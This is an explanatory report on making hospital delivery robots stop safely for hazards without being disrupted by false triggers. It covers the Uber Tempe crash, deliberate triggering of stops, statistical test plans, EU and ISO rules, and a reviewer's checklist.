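The danger is greatest when staff turn alarms off. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies and found reports of patients who died after staff had switched off alarms or monitors. The review included studies regardless of quality, and such reports can't show how often this happens, but they do show why a false alarm isn't harmless just because someone can silence it.

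The threshold rule can include this harm. Suppose a false stop does 1 unit of harm, a missed hazard does 1,000, and each false call to staff adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will miss a later real call. A false stop that also calls staff then does 1.1 units of expected harm.

When a stop clears by itself, the hospital robot should therefore record it and call staff only if such stops keep recurring. It should use one distinctive alert when someone may be hurt or trapped, and a quieter one when its route is blocked. If staff start silencing the distinctive alert, the hospital should find out why before an emergency occurs.

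### Whether safety may give way to availability

Some designers hold that they must never accept a higher risk of injury to keep a robot working. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when designers accept that risk. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly changed how it classified her and failed to predict her path.

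The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down until about a second before the crash. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it began only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

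The car was about 22 m from her when the delay began, based on NTSB's speed figures. Immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped much less than removing both restrictions. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it would use the maximum permitted braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

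Uber had a legitimate concern, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. But it could have made a false alarm less dangerous by having the car alert the operator and brake gently while the software checked the hazard. Instead, Uber chose to have the car do nothing for a second, long enough to travel almost 20 m at its speed.

Another argument for this position is that developers often judge rare hazards badly. Koopman notes that after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking that pedestrian an "insane hypothetical". A company that underestimates such cases will set its threshold too high, and the people it puts at risk have no say in the calculation.

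Others reply that a stop people can exploit can also injure people. Bonaci and colleagues concluded from experiments with a surgical robot that an emergency stop could make people less safe if an attacker can trigger it. Liu and colleagues argue that making a robot unavailable at a critical time can be as serious as making it do something dangerous. On this view, the term "availability" understates the danger when a surgeon cannot finish an operation.

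The surgical case supports this second position. If false commands keep halting the robot during an operation, the patient may bleed while it is stopped, yet this would count as a success under a rule that always prefers stopping. The case doesn't justify weakening the stop, though, because authentication would have blocked the attack.

A milder response also worked better in the same experiments. When altered commands demanded too much from the motors, the robot limited the current and moved more slowly. The volunteers whose results the team reported in detail all still completed their task. They were moving rubber blocks, so the result is weak evidence about surgery, but an attack that slows a robot at least leaves the surgeon some control. A hospital also needs staff and instruments ready to finish the operation by hand.

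The first position does better in the case of the Waymo passenger whose car stood still for about ten minutes while vandals attacked it. Driving off might have saved him from injury, but the car could also have mistaken a helpful passer-by for a vandal and killed them. Neither position rules out reversing into clear space. If there is none, the car has to stay where it is until help arrives.

Both positions are partly right. A designer should never accept more injuries to save a company money or a customer a few minutes. But when the stop itself could injure somebody, a designer who refuses to weigh that risk against the risk of continuing is ignoring one of them.

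Even then, raising the threshold is usually the worst way to balance them. Suppose the hospital robot is carrying an urgent dose, and each false stop has a 1 in 200 chance of harming the patient as badly as a missed hazard would harm a visitor. On the earlier scale, a false stop now has a weight of 6 instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 1 in 1,001 to about 1 in 168. The robot would then stop for a visitor only if the probability of danger were about six times as high as before, even though the visitor gains nothing from the delivery and hasn't agreed to the risk.

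If a porter can collect the medicine from a stopped robot within a few minutes, the chance of harming the patient might fall to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from a false stop would then be 1.1, and the threshold would be about 1 in 910. The hospital should pay for the porter and leave the visitor's protection as it is.

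## Testing the design and judging whether it is acceptable

Comparing false stops with missed hazards requires numbers that only tests can provide. A test plan for the hospital robot needs five measures. The hospital should set a limit for each one before the first trial, when nobody knows which limits the robot will miss. The limits in this table are examples.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example limit |
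|---|---|---|
| Genuine hazards answered | Hazards that the robot answered correctly and in time ÷ hazards presented | At least 99.9% for a person in its path |
| Disruption from false triggers | False triggers that disrupted the work in any form ÷ false triggers presented | At most 20% of false spoken warnings, with no more than 20 seconds lost each time |
| Harm from stops at random moments | Stops that ended in an unacceptable state ÷ all stops at random moments | Below 1%, and none in a fire doorway |
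| Time to recover | Time from the trigger until the robot is working again, as a median and for the slowest 5% | Median of 30 seconds after a protective stop |
| Spread | Robots stopped and people delayed by one trigger | One robot for anything a passer-by can do |

Disruption includes slowing down, waiting and calling staff unnecessarily, as in Steinberg and Gal's experiments with false warnings. The plan also needs trials with no trigger. If the robot stalls on one delivery in ten without a trigger, the false triggers didn't cause all the disruption in the other trials.

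### Why hazard response and disruption belong together

A robot can get a perfect score on one measure and still be useless. It would stop for every genuine hazard if it stopped at every signal, and it would never be disrupted if it ignored every signal.

Suppose an update cuts the disruption from false warnings from 60% to 15%, but the share of genuine warnings the robot responds to falls from 99% to 97%. If the maker published only the disruption figure, it could advertise a fourfold improvement even though the robot now misses three times as many genuine warnings. The maker must therefore publish both figures, and both must come from the same software and settings. Otherwise it could measure hazard response at a sensitive setting and disruption at a less sensitive one.

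*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a combined measure, the safe-success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task without an unacceptable violation. The survey also recommends dividing safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. Two robots that each complete 90 of 100 deliveries safely have the same safe-success rate, even if one failed the remaining ten because it stopped for fallen patients and the other because it stopped for curtains. The rate also counts a delivery delayed ten minutes by a false stop as a success, unless the definition of the task includes a deadline.

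### Running the tests

The tests should begin in simulation, move to an empty corridor with soft dummies in place of people, and end with a short pilot on one ward. Nobody should stand where a failed test could injure them.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing the robot's permission at random points and comparing its behavior to the approved exit plan. For the hospital robot, a tester could cancel the delivery at a randomly chosen time and record how long the wheels and arm took to react and where they stopped. The tester could also press the emergency button at other random times to collect the data on harm from stops.

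Running 60 trials in each of the delivery's five phases is better than choosing times at random from the whole delivery, which would test the handover too rarely. If a delivery takes 400 seconds and the patient and gripper hold the medicine together for four of them, only about three of 300 random trials will fall in that phase. To estimate the overall share of harmful stops, the tester weights each phase's share by how long the phase lasts.

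For the next test, staff place harmless objects such as boxes, parked trolleys and drip stands beside the robot's path, leaving enough room to pass. The robot should keep going. A tester can search for arrangements that cause needless stops, as the PlanFuzz tool did. In some trials, a child-sized dummy should emerge from behind a box, because a robot that has learned to ignore boxes might also react late to a child.

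To test how the robot responds to spoken warnings, someone outside the development team should shuffle, for example, 100 each of genuine warnings, false warnings and trials with no warning. The same people should speak the genuine and false warnings, with similar wording, so that the robot can't tell them apart by voice. Whoever scores the robot's response shouldn't know which kind of trial it was. The developers shouldn't see the wording beforehand, or they could tune the robot to pass the test. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) describes a proposal to test the AI models in autonomous healthcare robots with misleading text and images as well as audio.

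The network test cuts the connection for a fraction of a second, for ten seconds and for ten minutes, with the robot in a corridor, a lift and a doorway. The tester should also send a stop command just before a cut and check that the robot still obeys it. Reconnection needs testing too, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), says that losing or regaining a connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and specifically mentions unexpected starts. Disconnecting all ten robots at once would show whether they overload the supervisor with requests when the network returns.

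Finally, the tester repeats false triggers over a long run, such as one every five minutes for eight hours (96 in total), and mixes in a few genuine hazards at unannounced times. If the robot responds to the hazards in the first hour but misses one in the eighth, the false triggers may have disabled its protection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that long runs also reveal sensor drift, overheating, accumulating memory and changes in how people behave, so the tester should also record how quickly staff answer the robot's calls near the end of the day.

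### How many trials are enough

If the robot fails in a share p of trials, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, the result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 ÷ n.

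By this rule, 60 trials without a failure in the handover phase support only the claim that the failure rate for that phase is below about 5%. Even if the robot misses none of the 100 genuine warnings in the blind mix, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 3% of such warnings. Running 3,000 trials at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or 25 hours with all ten robots running at once.

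A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the team fixes the cause, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different robot. A maker that runs batches until one has no failures and reports only that batch hasn't shown a failure rate below 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the team tests 30 scenes ten times each, and the robot always behaves the same way in a given scene. Those 300 runs amount to only 30 trials, and if there are no failures, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping test cases by the mechanism behind them, so that nobody mistakes many variants of one problem for broad coverage.

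Even a 0.1% chance of failing to stop can be far too high. If each of the ten robots meets 200 people in its way every day, together they will fail to stop about twice a day. Tests of the whole robot can't show that a safety controller meets the much lower failure rates engineers expect of it. ISO 13849, the standard that defines the performance levels, sets level d at less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 34 years with ten robots running around the clock. Engineers instead rely on component data, duplicated channels and automatic fault checks. The trials are still necessary because they can reveal other problems, such as a reliable scanner pointing in the wrong direction.

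### An attacker who picks the worst moment

The calculation covers failures at randomly chosen moments. Suppose a stop causes harm only during half a second of a 400-second delivery. There is a 69% chance that 300 random trials would all miss that half-second and the robot would pass. But someone who can recognise the moment, perhaps because the arm has just reached over the bed, could cause the harm almost every time.

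An attacker can also keep trying. If each false trigger has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, about 700 triggers give an even chance of causing harm at least once. At one trigger a minute, that takes less than 12 hours.

Running more random trials is an inefficient way to find such moments. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* reports that automated searches find problems more efficiently than random sampling when they look for small safety margins, disagreements between sensors and poor chances of recovery. A stoppability monitor like the one Sun and colleagues built for a humanoid could guide the search. Once the search has found the worst moment, the team should run at least 300 trials at that moment and report the result separately from the average.

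A clean test result covers only the attacks that the team tried. The team can't tell from old trials how the robot will respond to a new way of imitating a warning. The reviewer therefore has to ask what would happen if such an attack worked. A design that keeps the robot out of fire doorways limits the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of.

### What standards and laws require

Most robot safety standards treat a stop as protection and contain little about people causing one on purpose. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

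| Standard or law | Current state | Deliberate triggering of a stop | Tampering with safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | 2025 edition published | Only marginally | Yes, through a security assessment |
| ISO 13849, reliability of safety controls | Part 1 revised in 2023 | No | Not its main subject |
| ISO 13482, service robots | New edition reached final draft by June 2026 | Not as a subject of its own | Partly, through protection against unauthorised use |
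| ISO 25785-1, industrial robots that must balance | In development | No published requirements | No published requirements |
| IEC 62443, security of industrial control systems | Published in several parts | Yes, through networks and software | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Where the stop creates a hazard, and for false remote commands | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply now, main product rules from 11 December 2027 | Yes, through digital attacks | Yes |

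ISO 10218 addresses unnecessary stops mainly through its separate normal stop. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. A fault that halts the robot for no reason doesn't count as dangerous, so a robot could reach performance level e and still stop several times an hour.

ISO 25785-1, a standard that matters for humanoids, was at an early draft stage in 2025, so a buyer should check its status before accepting a claim that a humanoid complies with it. Sárosi found that key safety standards were being adapted more slowly than the technology was developing.

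IEC 62443 is more useful against induced stops. It requires a control system to be able to keep working in a degraded mode during a denial-of-service attack, and it requires that access controls not prevent essential functions from operating. The series is for industrial systems, but a hospital can require the relevant parts in its contract.

The Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts covers only those "leading to a hazardous situation", and the Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The rule therefore doesn't cover a prankster who delays clean linen, but it probably covers one who strands the robot in a fire doorway. Delaying a dose of medicine is a borderline case that the maker should address in its risk assessment.

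The Regulation is stricter about remote control. Remote-controlled machinery may respond only to signals from the intended control units, and Poland's old railway radio would fail this requirement. A remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine. Read literally, this could block a remote stop when the camera has failed, which may be just when a supervisor wants one. The reviewer should ask how the maker has interpreted the rule and test a remote stop with the camera covered.

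The Regulation doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles, so it wouldn't have applied to the robotaxis stranded in San Francisco even if they had been in Europe. Dealers can keep selling machines that makers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027, so a hospital that buys a robot in February 2027 should ask which rules the robot meets.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, comes closest to treating a false stop as a harm in itself. Makers must protect the availability of essential functions, including against denial-of-service attacks, and limit the damage their products do to services that other devices provide. They must also protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes. It is less clear whether a false spoken warning counts as a denial-of-service attack, although it can have the same effect.

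The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. These duties also cover products already on the market, but the main rules generally don't. A robot sold in summer 2027 might therefore never have to meet the availability requirement unless the buyer puts it in the contract. EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that guidance for makers came out in July.

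The rules for AI in machinery are also changing. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain that a law agreed in May 2026 removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani, who represent European trade unions, warn of a gap until then because technical standards can't create protections the law lacks.

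The Machinery Regulation requires a specific conformity assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and it requires records of the decisions made by certain software-based safety systems to be kept for one year. The claim that it has no AI-specific duties equivalent to the AI Act's therefore goes slightly too far. But it doesn't replace the AI Act's rules on training data, so if the hospital robot uses an AI camera to detect people, the reviewer should ask whether the training data included patients in wheelchairs, on crutches and lying on the floor.

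None of these rules would stop someone from standing in front of the robot. The hospital has to set its own limits for that, and a certificate of conformity is no evidence that the robot meets them.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use the following list for the hospital robot. An item is unresolved if its evidence is missing, however confident the maker sounds.

| Question | Evidence needed |
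|---|---|
| Does the trigger table list everything that can stop the robot and who could gain from it? | The table, checked on the actual routes with porters and nurses |
| Does every phase of the task have a safe end state? | The exit plan, with results for withdrawn permission and emergency stops in each phase |
| Can anyone beside the robot stop it with one action? | A demonstration with the network and main computer switched off |
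| Does restarting after an emergency stop require a trained person on the spot? | Failed attempts to restart it remotely and without a badge |
| Does the robot reject false, altered and repeated commands? | Results from a security tester who doesn't work for the maker |
| Does it answer genuine hazards without giving way to false ones? | Both rates from the same software version, with the number of trials and the rate without triggers |
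| What happens at the worst moment? | The search method and at least 300 trials at the worst moment found |
| Can the robot free itself from a deadlock? | Trials in doorways and with other robots, with every protection for people still on |
| How far can one trigger spread? | A test with all ten robots and a limited number of staff |
| Does protection survive hours of false triggers? | Results hour by hour, including genuine hazards near the end |
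| Who answers when the robot refuses or calls for help? | The staff rota and the slowest response times, including at night |
| Which rules does the robot meet? | The declaration of conformity and a risk assessment that covers deliberate stops |
| Can staff find out why it stopped? | An incident log from which someone can reconstruct a staged false stop |
| What happens after a software update? | A record of the change, the tests repeated and a way back to the old version |

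Staff also have duties that a robot's maker can't do for them. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the American standards for industrial mobile robots now include a part on users' responsibilities in daily operation. That part could help a hospital decide who inspects the robots and trains new staff, although it isn't written for hospitals.

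The incident log should include unexpected stops, near misses, repeated attempts, refusals and corrections by staff, as well as injuries. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends using synchronised clocks and recording the software version, what the robot observed, what it proposed and did, and who authorised it and when. Without these details, a technician may never learn that the planner had accepted a false warning. The reviewer can test the log by staging a false stop and asking someone who wasn't there to explain it from the records.

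The contract should give the hospital its own copy of the records, with limits on who can see patients' details. The hospital shouldn't rely on the legal requirements alone. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep safety software records available for five years after an upload, but only to show compliance when an authority asks. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security logs but lets users opt out of them.

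A log with no harmful stops is weak evidence of safety. If ten robots each work 300 hours in a month without a harmful stop, the same calculation as before supports a rate below about one harmful stop per 1,000 hours. That rate can't be used to predict how the robots would cope with an attacker, because perhaps nobody attacked them that month.

After an update, the reviewer has to decide which tests to repeat. A spelling correction on the screen needs hardly any, while a new AI model needs the whole blind mix again. A replaced scanner, a new ward or a change to the network can also invalidate old results. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so a hospital can fix a vulnerability without changing how the robot plans its deliveries.

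For a routine update, the hospital could update one robot, repeat the relevant tests and watch it for a week before updating the other nine. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the hospital could spend an hour testing the emergency button, the restart, and the response to a dummy in the path and to loss of the network, install the fix on all ten robots, and run the remaining tests during the following week.
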